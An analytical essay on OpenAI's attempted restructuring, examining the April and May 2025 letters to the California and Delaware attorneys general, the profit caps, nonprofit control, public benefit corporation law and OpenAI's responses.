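The answer about grants is less convincing than the others. Not for Private Gain cites tax filings in which the nonprofit reported about $10.3 million in grants for 2020 and $2.6 million for 2023. These filings show that the nonprofit could give money away, but also that it gave very little. It could give far more if it had billions of dollars in shares to sell, although it could have received ordinary shares without giving up control.

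### Can leading the field serve the mission?

The signatories accepted that staying competitive can serve OpenAI's mission. They quoted, as part of OpenAI's founding strategy, the Charter's statement that it has to work at the cutting edge of AI because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". The best argument for the restructuring is that a nonprofit with full control of a company nobody will fund has little influence over AGI, so a director could sincerely believe that the mission would do better if the nonprofit had a smaller say in a leading company.

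The argument needs evidence that investors would have refused to invest while the nonprofit stayed in control, but their known demands concerned the capital structure. Within two weeks of the letter's publication, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, which suggests that the investment had not depended on ending that control.

OpenAI also had to show that humanity would be better off if it reached AGI before its rivals. The signatories disputed this, citing press reports about its record. OpenAI had reportedly cut back safety testing and rushed some of it to meet a release date. It had broken a promise to give 20 percent of its computing power to its AGI safety team, and had lobbied privately against regulation that it supported in public. The signatories concluded that the main thing distinguishing OpenAI from its competitors was its duty to humanity, which the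 plan would remove.

The conclusion has some force, because OpenAI could not rely on its charitable character to justify giving it up. But the letter listed only OpenAI's failings, so it gave reason to distrust OpenAI without showing that Google, Anthropic or any other company would behave better.

The signatories' answer on China is also incomplete, because OpenAI could help another American project only if a deserving one existed and wanted the help. They suggested that a profit-driven OpenAI might harm American interests, as they thought the chip maker Nvidia was doing by lobbying for looser export controls. But one chip maker's lobbying is weak evidence of how an AI developer would behave.

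### The record under nonprofit control

OpenAI did everything on the signatories' list while the nonprofit was in charge. In footnote 71, Not for Private Gain acknowledges the objection that the old structure had failed to restrain the company and that the public would lose little without it. It replies that if OpenAI breaks an enforceable commitment, the remedy is to enforce it.

The reply is legally sound, because an attorney general can start to use a neglected power but cannot use one that no longer exists. In practice, though, the power's value depends on whether directors and officials are willing to use it. The board failed to uphold its dismissal of Altman in November 2023, and Delaware did not open its review until nearly a year later. The signatories partly conceded this, writing that the safeguards had apparently not been enough to stop management from trying to remove those protections.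 They therefore also asked for a more independent board with its own staff and better information.

The letter's case for the old structure depended on people using it better than they had before. The conditions that the attorneys general of both states obtained in October 2025 are some evidence that they, at least, could do so.

### What a court would probably have accepted

How a court reviewed the plan would have depended largely on who approved it. Under Delaware's business judgment rule, according to the state's account of its corporate law, a court does not second-guess a decision if most of the directors had no conflicting interest, took due care and acted in good faith. *Oberly* modifies this rule for charities. If directors with a personal interest approve a deal, they must prove that both the price and their conduct were entirely fair. If disinterested directors approve it, the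 attorney general has the burden of proof. The Delaware Supreme Court wrote that review in such a case should be more searching than for an ordinary company, but did not decide how much more.

The signatories asked which directors had taken part in the decision and whether any of them would receive shares. Press reports conflicted over whether Altman would get equity in the new company, and he denied rumours of a 7 percent stake.

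A judge would probably decide for herself what OpenAI's articles mean, since the Delaware justices treated that as a question of law. She would be more likely to defer to disinterested directors on forecasts, such as how much capital the company needed or how quickly it would fall behind without it. How much control matters to the mission is a question of both law and forecasting. If the directors had compared several alternatives and recorded why the mission would fare better under the new plan, an attorney general would have struggled to call the plan a palpable threat. If they had considered only the company's finances, the case against it would have been much stronger. The signatories did not know which the directors had done, and their first request was that the two offices find out.

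OpenAI had two other legal arguments available. US nonprofit law has tended to give boards wide authority to redefine their organisations' purposes, and OpenAI had already amended its articles in 2020. Courts can also adapt a charitable trust under the doctrine of cy pres. According to Brody (2004), a scholar of nonprofit law, judges ask what the donor would have wanted had they foreseen the change in circumstances. The enormous cost of AI research might count as such a change. But both arguments depend on a need to change the purpose, and OpenAI insisted that its mission would stay the same.

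In *Oberly*, the justices also wrote that an attorney general who fails to challenge a self-interested deal effectively ratifies it on behalf of the charity's beneficiaries. Under *Holt*, a dissenting OpenAI director could have sued in California, but the signatories were not directors, so they needed Bonta or Jennings to take up their argument.

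## The six safeguards and the other demands in the April letter

The signatories asked Bonta and Jennings to make OpenAI explain its plan and to keep the nonprofit in control. To show what that control protected, Not for Private Gain compared OpenAI's existing structure with the December 2024 plan on six points, which the signatories called governance safeguards. The table gives the signatories' verdicts and the origin of each safeguard.

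| Safeguard | Origin | Existing structure | December 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | The LLC's operating agreement | Yes | No |
| Leaders owe the purpose a duty that the attorneys general can enforce | The nonprofit's articles and Delaware charity law | Yes | No |
| Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit owns the excess | Agreements with investors from 2019 on | Yes | Rumoured no |
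| Most directors are independent | OpenAI's 2019 partnership terms | Yes | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit, for humanity's benefit | The nonprofit's control and the Microsoft contract | Yes | No by default |
| OpenAI will stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI, and help it | The 2018 Charter | Yes | Unknown |

Only the first two verdicts on the plan rested on what OpenAI had published, while the third relied on press reports. "No by default" meant that neither the plan nor Delaware law gave the nonprofit any claim to AGI, though OpenAI could still have arranged one. OpenAI had said nothing about the remaining two. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety kept these distinctions when it summarised the letter in *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, but a reader who only counted the "yes" entries could easily have missed them.

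The entries in the "yes" column are also somewhat uncertain, because OpenAI never published the whole operating agreement and the signatories knew it only from the passages OpenAI chose to quote.

### Putting the mission before profit

The first two safeguards worked together. If the LLC's managers wanted to release a model that the nonprofit's directors thought dangerous, the directors could stop them through the manager entity they controlled, and investors had already agreed that the mission came before their returns. If the directors instead allowed the release to please investors, they would breach their duty to the charity, and either attorney general could sue them.

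OpenAI had warned investors that it might never make a profit and could put all its cash back into research without owing them anything, as its lawyers recalled in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). The operating agreement advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", according to TechRepublic. Investors who had signed such terms would have had little ground for complaint if the directors chose safety over revenue.

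Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat in November 2023 that managers must normally put profit first, and he doubted that Microsoft, the largest investor, would have waived that duty (*OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI*). The published passages suggest that it had, since they bound every investor. But Microsoft's own contract was private, so the public could not check.

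Under the December plan, only the PBC's shareholders could have sued over how its directors balanced profit and the mission. The signatories concluded that every challenge would come from people with a financial reason to favour profit.

That goes slightly too far, because the nonprofit would also have been a large shareholder. Not for Private Gain later estimated the nonprofit's proposed stake at 9 to 19 percent, and an attorney general could have pressed its directors to sue. However, the nonprofit would have had to persuade a judge that the PBC's directors had balanced the interests wrongly, whereas under the old structure it could have told the company what to do.

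### How the profit cap worked

In 2019 OpenAI limited its first investors to 100 times what they put in. An investor received the earnings of the stake or 100 times the investment, whichever was smaller, and the nonprofit received the rest. For an investment of $10 million, the limit was $1 billion:

| The stake earns | The investor receives | The nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $500 million | Nothing |
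| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| $50 billion | $1 billion | $49 billion |

TechCrunch used the same $10 million example in its March 2019 report and noted critics' view that the profits were limited "in name only". Its reporter thought a cap of 10 or 20 times the investment might have worked as well. With a 20-fold cap, an investor whose $10 million stake earned $5 billion would have received $200 million, and the nonprofit would have received $4.8 billion.

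OpenAI set its profit cap at a level almost no ordinary investment would reach because it expected AGI to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe its investors and staff. Altman once said that a successful AGI company might capture all future value in the universe, and that no single group of investors should have that. If AGI had made OpenAI such a fortune, the cap would have sent most of it to a charity.

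This also made the nonprofit's right to the excess hard to price. If the $10 million stake had one chance in fifty of earning $5 billion, and otherwise earned less than $1 billion, the right would be worth $80 million on average. That is eight times the original investment, although the right would probably never pay out. The nonprofit's reported 2 percent of the equity is therefore a poor measure of what it stood to lose.

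The 100-fold cap applied only to the first round. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor and expected them to be lower. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not in the first round and had a different cap. By 2021 Altman was describing the cap as being in "single digits", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. The lower caps weaken Zingales's argument that the cap hardly constrained fundraising, because the investors OpenAI needed in 2025 were not offered the 2019 terms.

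The caps could also change. According to *Non-profit motives*, a 2023 article from The Economist, OpenAI altered its rules so that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. If the increases compound, a 100-fold cap doubles by the fourth increase and passes 500-fold by the ninth, in 2033, when the investor in the example could keep the whole $5 billion. The nonprofit controlled OpenAI when the company made this change, so nonprofit control did not guarantee a fixed cap.

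The nonprofit's right to profits above the cap had stronger legal protection than the level of the cap. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the nonprofit's charitable assets were mainly this right and its own capped stake, which it had received in 2019 in return for assets it gave the company. An attorney general must protect a charity's assets, and could have objected if the nonprofit gave up the right for less than it was worth.

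Reuters had reported that investors made recent funding conditional on removing the profit cap. OpenAI had not commented, so the signatories wrote "rumored no". They could have been firmer, since the December plan promised ordinary shares, which have no upper limit on returns. OpenAI confirmed in May 2025 that it would remove the caps.

### A majority-independent board

This safeguard was based on the 2019 limits on directors' financial stakes and on Altman's assurance to the Senate that most directors were independent and held no equity.

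OpenAI defined independence narrowly, as owning no equity, though a chief executive without shares may still care a great deal about the company's growth. In November 2023 three of the six directors, Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, worked for OpenAI, so it could claim an independent majority only under that definition.

The safeguard had legal value all the same, because *Oberly* makes a deal easier to challenge if directors with a personal interest approved it.

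Delaware law does not require a PBC's board to have an independent majority, and OpenAI had not said whether its new company's board would have one. Without that commitment, investors with enough votes could have filled the board with people who shared their interests.

### AGI and the Microsoft contract

The signatories wrote that AGI would belong to the nonprofit, whereas Altman had said in *Testimony of Sam Altman Before the US Senate* that the nonprofit would "govern" AGI technologies. The nonprofit could do this without holding the patents or the model itself, because it controlled the company that held them. Its claim to AGI depended on that control, and the December plan would have ended both.

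Microsoft could have weakened the claim in another way. In 2019 it became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling technology short of AGI. Brockman told Fortune that OpenAI could choose whether to license any given technology. By 2023 OpenAI stated on its website that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms covered only "pre-AGI technology". Microsoft would have no right to AGI once the nonprofit's board decided that OpenAI had reached it.

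This exclusion left the nonprofit free to decide what to do with AGI. It could offer cheap access, hand the technology to a government body, or keep it off the market if selling it was too dangerous. If Microsoft had held a licence, it could have kept selling AGI after the nonprofit decided that nobody should, and the signatories' demand for nonprofit ownership would have meant much less.

The exclusion depended on the board being willing to use it. An AGI declaration would have ended Microsoft's access, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, so the directors would have had to cut off the company's largest backer. Casey saw no legal obstacle to their making the decision, but he expected a "big dispute" if OpenAI was sincere about its mission. TechRepublic reported that the companies' contract might define AGI as a product that generates $100 billion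 in profits. If so, Microsoft could keep its licence until profits reached that level, even if a system already outperformed humans at most valuable work.

Accounts also differ on whether investors were supposed to profit from AGI. The Economist wrote that AGI was not meant to generate a financial return. But OpenAI's 2019 announcement said the company hoped to work out how to earn a return only after creating safe AGI, which implies that investors would be paid from it, up to their caps.

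By December 2024, according to the Financial Times, Microsoft and OpenAI were discussing whether to drop the exclusion. The signatories therefore asked the attorneys general to find out who would own AGI and whether Microsoft would have the same rights to it as to OpenAI's existing models.

### The stop-and-assist commitment

OpenAI made this promise in its Charter because it feared a late race to AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions". The other project had to share OpenAI's values and care about safety. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

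In 2019 OpenAI added that it was willing to merge with such an organisation even if investors received nothing. The operating agreement gave this promise force inside the company by ranking the Charter's principles above profit. Altman said in 2023 that the structure allowed OpenAI to stop and assist. Directors of an ordinary company who stopped competing in order to help a rival would expect their shareholders to sue.

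The commitment left OpenAI to decide whether a rival shared its values, and the Charter set out no procedure for judging how close a rival was to building AGI. OpenAI could avoid ever acting on the promise by finding every competitor unworthy of help. An attorney general would have struggled to prove OpenAI wrong, because the wording leaves so much to opinion.

On the first weakness, the signatories asked whether OpenAI thought other leading AI companies were not aligned with its mission, and why. If OpenAI named even one that was aligned, the only remaining issue would be how close that company was to AGI. This might soon have mattered, since Altman predicted in January 2025 that someone would probably develop AGI during the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029.

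OpenAI had not said whether the PBC would keep the Charter. The signatories warned that the new company could adopt the Charter's commitment to step aside and later drop it for commercial reasons. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that did not mention stepping aside, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, although it kept the Charter on its website.

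### The thirteen questions

The first request to the attorneys general was to investigate. Four questions concerned the board's reasons:

1. Is removing the nonprofit's control the best way to advance the charitable purpose, and what analyses and alternatives did the board consider?
2. Why did the safeguards that Altman praised in May 2023 become obstacles by September 2024?
3. Altman has often said that for-profit status creates perverse incentives for anyone building AGI. Is that still true, and if not, why not?
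4. How much did investors' pressure matter? Did the board approve a funding round that depended on the restructuring, and what did it know when it did so?

Two concerned directors with something to gain:

5. Which directors have taken part in the decision, or will, and what conflicts does each have?
6. Would any director receive shares or another personal interest in the PBC?

The other seven asked about the plan itself:

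7. How would the PBC govern itself, and who would sit on its board?
8. What would keep the company's actions consistent with the mission, its systems safe and AGI's benefits from going first to investors?
9. Who could do anything about it if the PBC clearly harmed humanity?
10. Would the PBC commit itself again to the Charter, including the stop-and-assist commitment?
11. Does OpenAI believe that its rivals are not aligned with the mission, and that humanity would be in danger if one of them built AGI first?
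12. Would the caps remain for new and past investors, who would receive the excess, and what would the nonprofit get in return for any change?
13. Who would own and control AGI, and what rights would Microsoft have?

The questions about the board's reasons and conflicts mattered most for a lawsuit, because the answers would affect how much a judge deferred to the directors. Question 12 mattered most for judging whether the nonprofit's new shares were fair compensation. The signatories wanted the attorneys general to obtain OpenAI's internal estimates of the profits above the caps, which outsiders would need to make that judgment.

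OpenAI partly answered question 4 in its May reply to a separate petition. Its lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to invest, which they blamed on the lack of "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests", and that the investments it did secure were "conditioned on near-term structure changes". The post *What OpenAI told California's attorney general* read this as an admission that nonprofit oversight had put investors off, but the lawyers' complaint was about capital structure. The reply confirmed that investors had pressed for a change, but not whether they had asked for this particular restructuring.

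### Keeping control and repairing the board

The second request was to stop the planned restructuring and preserve the safeguards. Here the signatories asked for a little more than their table described. They wanted the mission to come before winning the race to AGI as well as before profit, and they wanted directors and people with a special interest in the matter to be able to enforce it, along with the attorneys general. They asked that above-cap profits go "exclusively and directly" to benefiting humanity, which would rule out spending them on a company's growth. They were more flexible about AGI, which they said could belong to a body similar to the nonprofit as long as its only responsibility was to use AGI for humanity's benefit.

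Because management had been able to push for the old structure's removal, they also asked for six changes to the board:

- The removal of any director found to have undermined the integrity of the restructuring decision.
- A majority with no direct or indirect personal interest in the for-profit company.
- Enough expertise to recognise when the company was acting against the mission.
- Staff and a budget suited to overseeing thousands of employees and a business valued at $300 billion.
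- Regular updates on any activity that might conflict with the mission, and prompt, detailed answers to directors' questions.
- Oversight of these changes by the attorneys general or an independent body they appointed, with close scrutiny of every board decision until the changes were in place.

The requests for staff and information addressed the most practical problem, which was that even independent part-time directors cannot easily object to a product if they learn about it only from the executives selling it. The request for independence was broader than OpenAI's own definition, since the word "indirect" could cover a director whose other company did business with OpenAI.

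OpenAI's lawyers could point to some improvements the board had made after November 2023: five more independent directors, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, a whistleblower hotline and a Mission & Strategy Committee. Their list did not include staff or a budget for the directors.

### What the attorneys general could impose

Bonta and Jennings had more power to get answers to the letter's thirteen questions than to secure its other demands. Bonta could demand documents and sworn testimony, and Jennings could refuse to finish her review until she had what she needed. These powers would have been enough to establish what the board had considered and which directors stood to gain. The officials could also make directors explain what the PBC intended to do, but the answers would not commit the company to doing it.

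Either office could also have sued to stop the transfer of control or to challenge the price of the nonprofit's claims. A judge would have decided the case, but the signatories' argument was strong enough to make a lawsuit a serious risk for OpenAI. Removing directors would have been harder, since the justices had left Kirby in charge in *Oberly*.

The board reforms mostly needed OpenAI's agreement, because general charity law requires directors to be loyal and careful but does not set how many staff they must hire or how often executives must brief them. Bonta faced a further difficulty because, under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state where a corporation is registered governs its internal management, and OpenAI is registered in Delaware. OpenAI's lawyers declined to argue the point in May 2025, while their talks with both offices were going well, but they did not concede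 it.

The future PBC's duties also depended on OpenAI's consent. Not for Private Gain noted in May that Delaware lets a company write almost any lawful rule for its directors into its certificate of incorporation. OpenAI could therefore have used the certificate to put the mission above profit or make the stop-and-assist commitment binding, but the PBC did not yet exist, and an attorney general could not write its certificate. Neither official could make new investors accept a cap. Excluding AGI from Microsoft's licence required the agreement of Microsoft, which neither office supervised as a charity.

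OpenAI's investors had set deadlines that gave it good reason to consent to some of these demands. In October 2025 it accepted an independent board majority and the Charter for the PBC, but the profit caps, the nonprofit's right to govern AGI and Microsoft's exclusion from AGI all ended.

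## The May 2025 change of plan and the follow-up letter

On 5 May 2025, twelve days after the April letter became public, OpenAI dropped the most disputed part of its December plan and announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business. It credited talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general for the decision. OpenAI kept most of the plan. The LLC would still become a PBC with the same mission as the nonprofit, and the nonprofit would still become a large shareholder, with a stake that independent financial advisers would support.

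The plan would remove the profit caps. Altman told employees that everyone would now hold ordinary stock, because the capped structure had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI but did not "in a world of many great AGI companies". This is a weak reason for ending the caps. If competition keeps OpenAI's profits modest, few investors will reach their caps, so keeping them would make little difference to investors. The caps were meant for the case in which one company gets far ahead, and Altman did not claim that this could no longer happen.

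OpenAI said little about how the nonprofit's control would work. It told reporters on a call that the nonprofit would choose the PBC's directors, who at first would probably be the nonprofit's own directors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI Reverses Course, Says Its Nonprofit Will Continue to Control Business*. The next day, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's For-Profit Overhaul Is Far From Being a Done Deal* (2025) described the reversal as partial.

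SoftBank had the right to take back $10 billion of a $30 billion investment if the restructuring failed, but it did not seem troubled by the change of plan. According to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*, SoftBank's finance chief told analysts that "nothing has really changed" from the company's perspective. Investors may have been calm because they were getting the ordinary shares they had asked for, or because they expected the nonprofit's control to be weak.

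### A step that might be in the right direction

The May follow-up letter, which had five signatories, said that the new plan "might be a step in the right direction". The signatories hedged because OpenAI had published so few details. It had promised "control" without defining it, and had not claimed that the nonprofit would hold a majority of the shares. The Financial Times had reported in February that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, partly to fend off Musk's bid, so the signatories assumed that the nonprofit would somehow control the votes. Otherwise, they judged the plan by the Delaware rules that apply when a company adds no special terms.

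On that basis, Not For Private Gain (2025) changed only three of the six verdicts in its table of safeguards. The priority of the mission over profit and the enforceable duty to advance the mission went from "no" to "no by default", meaning that OpenAI could still write them into the new company's documents. The profit caps went from "rumored no" to "no".

The follow-up letter covers only the mission's priority and the enforceable duty. It warns that giving up the caps and the nonprofit's claim to AGI could transfer extraordinary wealth and power from the public to investors, but it sets both issues aside and treats a legal duty to put the mission first as most important. This was a sensible choice for a short letter to officials who were already negotiating, although it reduced the pressure on OpenAI over the caps.

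### Directors who balance

The signatories objected mainly that the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the mission against other interests, including profit, whereas the LLC's agreement had put the mission first. Having the nonprofit choose the directors would not change this, because they would owe the same duty as directors elected by investors and might decide that it required them to favour profit in a given case. The nonprofit could dismiss such a director, but the signatories argued in a footnote that the replacement would face the same circumstances and might have to make the same choice.

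The footnote overstates the problem. A PBC director meets her fiduciary duties if her decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This rule protects a director who delays a product for safety reasons as well as one who releases it. A nonprofit that chose cautious directors could therefore expect them to be cautious, and investors would struggle to punish them for it. But the law would only permit the directors to put the mission first, whereas the LLC's agreement had required it.

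Under the statute, the PBC's directors also have no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit, so humanity, the nonprofit's beneficiary, would have no claim of its own against the PBC. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, a director without a conflict of interest who fails to balance competing interests properly has not acted disloyally or in bad faith. The PBC could therefore free its directors from paying damages for that failure, as companies commonly do for carelessness but cannot do for disloyalty or bad faith.

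### Who can sue a PBC

Shareholders who sue to enforce the balancing rule must together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares. At the $300 billion valuation of OpenAI's spring funding round, 2 percent was worth $6 billion. For a company listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough. The nonprofit would have easily met either threshold.

Shareholders also receive most of the information. A PBC must report to them at least every two years on its goals for the public benefit, how it measures progress and how well it has done. It does not have to publish the report unless its certificate or bylaws require it to.

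The signatories called a PBC's obligation to its public benefit "toothless in practice", pointing to the lack of reported cases. That lack could mean that suing is hopeless, or that the form was still new and few disputes had reached a judge.

A ruling in July 2026 made the first explanation more likely. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco) describes *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management* as the first decision to address the duties of a PBC's directors. The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students and was running out of cash. Two of its lenders offered money on terms that could raise their share of the company from about 25 to 85 percent. They could convert debt into stock at $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in the company's last funding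 round, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). A committee of independent directors looked for better offers, then accepted the lenders' offer. Other shareholders sued, complaining that the search had been too limited.

In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must try to get shareholders the best price available. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that this rule does not apply to a PBC, because its directors must balance three interests. He reasoned that to show a PBC's directors were uninformed, a plaintiff must allege that they failed to inform themselves about all three. The shareholders had conceded that the committee was disinterested and had attacked only its search for a better price, so he dismissed the suit.

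Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, concluded that the statute works as a business judgment rule for PBC directors. Cook left open whether a stricter review, which he called "PBC enhanced scrutiny", might apply to some sales of control. The plaintiffs sued over money and lost, so the case is not an example of anyone enforcing a public benefit. But it suggests that a shareholder would find it very hard to enforce one, as the signatories had claimed a year earlier. It also strengthens the position of directors who turn down money for the sake of a mission.

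### Electing directors and managing a company

Under the LLC's agreement, the nonprofit could decide what the company did. A shareholder in a corporation has less power, however many votes it holds. The signatories quoted the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Weinstein Enterprises v. Orloff* (2005) to show this.

George Orloff owned shares in Weinstein Enterprises, a family company that held 45 percent of a listed property company, J.W. Mays. He was selling his shares and wanted Mays's confidential property records for the buyer, who competed with Mays. A lower court ordered Weinstein to produce the records, but Mays's outside directors refused to hand them over. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the order, holding that Weinstein was Mays's controlling shareholder but had no power to make Mays's board release the records. The court quoted the law professor Deborah DeMott, who had written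 that once a parent company has elected directors, it "does not have a right thereafter to interfere".

*Weinstein* concerned access to records, and Mays had independent directors and outside shareholders to protect. OpenAI's nonprofit might have far more influence over a board it had chosen itself. Directly after the lines quoted in the follow-up, DeMott also wrote that shareholders have latent power because they can replace directors. A commentary carried by Refinitiv (2025) considered this power from the investors' side, arguing that a nonprofit with extra votes could block decisions that clashed with the mission and so limit OpenAI's growth. *Weinstein* therefore supports the narrower claim that the nonprofit could choose directors but no longer give them orders. The signatories noted that even its power to dismiss directors was uncertain.

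### What the attorneys general could reach

Bonta and Jennings could influence OpenAI's business only through the nonprofit's directors, so they would lose any power the nonprofit lost. The signatories wrote that the two offices could not directly challenge a PBC board's decision to put profit ahead of purpose unless it broke criminal law.

This supervision would be harder if the same people sat on both boards. A director would have to put the mission first when acting for the nonprofit, and balance it against profit when acting for the PBC. The overlap would keep the nonprofit well informed about the business. But if the PBC's board made a bad decision, the nonprofit's directors would be responsible for removing themselves from that board, and an attorney general would have to question them if they did not.

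### The changes the signatories wanted

The follow-up asked the attorneys general to require one change to the directors' duty, and one of two ways to enforce it.

- **The duty.** The PBC's certificate of incorporation should state that officers and directors owe their primary duty to the mission and the Charter, and that all other interests come second. The wording should protect the mission at least as well as the LLC's agreement did.
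- **Stronger nonprofit powers.** OpenAI should give the nonprofit, by contract, at least the powers it had under the LLC's agreement, above all the power to dismiss the PBC's directors and executives. Nobody should be able to amend or dilute these powers later.
- **Or another enforcer.** The certificate should otherwise create an enforcement regime at least as independent and robust as supervision by the two attorneys general.

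The duty is the most precise of these requests, but the signatories did not discuss whether Delaware law allows it. The state's statute requires a PBC's directors to balance three interests, and a certificate may not contradict state law, so a court might have to decide whether a certificate can rank one interest above the others. According to Not for Private Gain, OpenAI's final terms in October adopted the ranking only for safety and security decisions.

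The two enforcement options are less definite. The signatories proposed the LLC agreement's list of powers as a baseline without having seen it, though the attorneys general could demand a copy. They did not say who the alternative enforcer would be, who would pay for it, or how it would learn what the company was doing. Giving the nonprofit stronger powers was more practical, because the nonprofit already existed and the attorneys general already supervised it.

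### One model release under three sets of rules

Suppose OpenAI has a model ready to sell and expects it to bring in $3 billion over the next six months. Its testers report that the model could help an unskilled criminal break into a bank's network, and that fixing this would take the same six months. The managers want to release it now, but the nonprofit's directors think that would be unsafe.

| | LLC agreement | Default PBC | PBC with the follow-up's changes |
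|---|---|---|---|
| What decides the matter | The mission comes before profit | Directors balance the mission, investors and others affected | The mission comes before profit |
| Can the nonprofit order a delay? | Yes, through the manager entity | No | Yes, with the LLC's powers; otherwise the other enforcer must act |
| What can it do if the PBC's board refuses? | There is no such board | Replace the directors, if it has that power, or sue as a shareholder | Dismiss directors and executives |
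| What can an attorney general do? | Sue the nonprofit's directors if they allow the release | Press the nonprofit to use its votes or sue | Hold the nonprofit to its stronger powers |

Under the LLC agreement, the nonprofit's directors can simply tell the company to wait, at the cost of six months' revenue.

In a default PBC, the directors decide whether to release the model. If they read the testers' report, have no conflict of interest and conclude that the benefits of the release outweigh the danger, the statute protects them. The nonprofit could sue, but it would have to show that no sensible person would have approved the release, which is hard if some of the company's own experts had approved it. Replacing the directors is more promising, since new ones could lawfully choose the delay. But the nonprofit would have to act before the release, and OpenAI could not recall a model whose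 weights it had already published.

Under the follow-up's changes, the directors would no longer weigh the $3 billion against the mission, but they could still disagree about what the mission requires. Altman told employees on 5 May that getting AI tools to people was among the most direct ways of fulfilling the mission, so a director could argue in good faith that the benefit to millions of users would outweigh the harm done by the criminals. Even with the mission first, someone must still judge the danger, so the signatories asked for an enforcer as well as a duty.

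### OpenAI's letter of 15 May

OpenAI's lawyers wrote to Bonta three days after the date of the follow-up letter, in response to the *Petition for Attorney General Action* that California nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had sent him on 9 April. Their reply also settled some of the questions in the follow-up.

OpenAI told Bonta that the nonprofit would have "sole power to appoint PBC directors" and could remove them at any time and for any reason. The nonprofit would also have to consent to significant decisions, such as a sale of the company or a change to its mission. The signatories had asked for the power of removal, among other things, and it makes the nonprofit's position in the example above much stronger. But OpenAI's lawyers did not mention a right to dismiss executives directly or to veto a product, and they confirmed that the PBC's directors would have to balance three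 interests. They wrote that the company would remain under the nonprofit's control "just as" the LLC was, which is true of who chooses the directors but not of who manages the business.

Tyler Whitmer, who co-wrote the follow-up letter, told Obsolete that he was glad about the power to hire and fire directors but that it was "a far cry from the direct control" the nonprofit had over the LLC. He objected that enforcement would pass from public officials to self-interested shareholders, though the nonprofit would be one of those shareholders.

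The lawyers rejected the petition's main claims:

- **Conversion.** They denied that the nonprofit was becoming a for-profit company, since only the LLC would change its form. They criticised the petitioners for writing that OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. That had been a fair description of the plan in April, as Obsolete pointed out, and it was OpenAI that had changed its position since.
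- **Diverted assets.** The petitioners argued that OpenAI had let charitable assets serve private profit. The lawyers replied that the nonprofit still held its stakes in the LLC, and that an independent valuation had supported the 2019 exchange.
- **Tax status.** The petitioners thought that investors' large claims on OpenAI's profits broke the rules for tax-exempt charities. The lawyers compared OpenAI to Mozilla, whose foundation controls the company that makes the Firefox browser. But the lawyers described Google and Yahoo as Mozilla's commercial partners, while OpenAI had sold investors a share of its profits. They were on firmer ground in noting that Bonta's own office had recently left such questions to the federal tax authority.
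- **Remedies.** With the nonprofit staying in control, the lawyers argued, there was no transfer of control for Bonta to stop or to price.

The answer on assets addresses whether the nonprofit was paid, but not the petitioners' harder question of whether its control of the company was effective. They accepted that the 2019 structure was lawful because the nonprofit's board controlled the company, but argued that the failed dismissal of Altman in November 2023 showed that this control was ineffective. If so, a promise to preserve that control meant less than it seemed to.

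The lawyers replied that the board had emerged "stronger than ever", and named eight independent directors, including the AI safety researcher Zico Kolter and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers. They also quoted the brief from Musk's lawsuit in which former employees called the nonprofit's control crucial for recruiting and keeping staff. This was awkward for OpenAI, which had blamed its structure for making hiring difficult. The two claims are compatible only if recruits objected to the unfamiliar capped interests but liked the nonprofit's control, as the April signatories had argued.

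The lawyers mentioned Musk nearly twenty times in their letter, by Obsolete's count, and wrote that the petitioners' positions echoed those of competitors. Orson Aguilar, a leader of the California coalition, complained that OpenAI was implying his members worked with Musk while also emailing them offers of partnership. The Not for Private Gain group said it had taken no money from any competitor.

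The sharpest dispute was over why OpenAI's staff had demanded Altman's return in 2023. The petitioners had attributed it to the employees' financial stakes, and the lawyers answered that there was "zero support for that outrageous claim". A former employee who had signed the staff demand called the lawyers' answer "a blatant lie". The former employee told Obsolete that staff were about to sell shares in a tender offer at the time, and that some, including the former employee, had millions of dollars at stake. But the former employee also said that many staff did not trust Altman and signed because they thought the company would otherwise die. This account suggests mixed motives, but it is one anonymous person's view of why hundreds of people signed.

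The former employee also dismissed the idea that the new board was stronger, claiming that a supermajority of its members were loyal to Altman. The directors' lack of equity in OpenAI neither proves nor disproves this. If the claim was right, the nonprofit's power to remove the PBC's directors would belong to people unlikely to use it against him.

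## The August 2025 letter asking OpenAI for answers

After May 2025 the organisers had less to ask the attorneys general to stop, because OpenAI had promised that the nonprofit would keep control and was discussing the details privately with both offices. Dorff and Whitmer argued in *OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose* that the company "must commit to more than what it has disclosed so far". In August the organisers put their questions to OpenAI itself.

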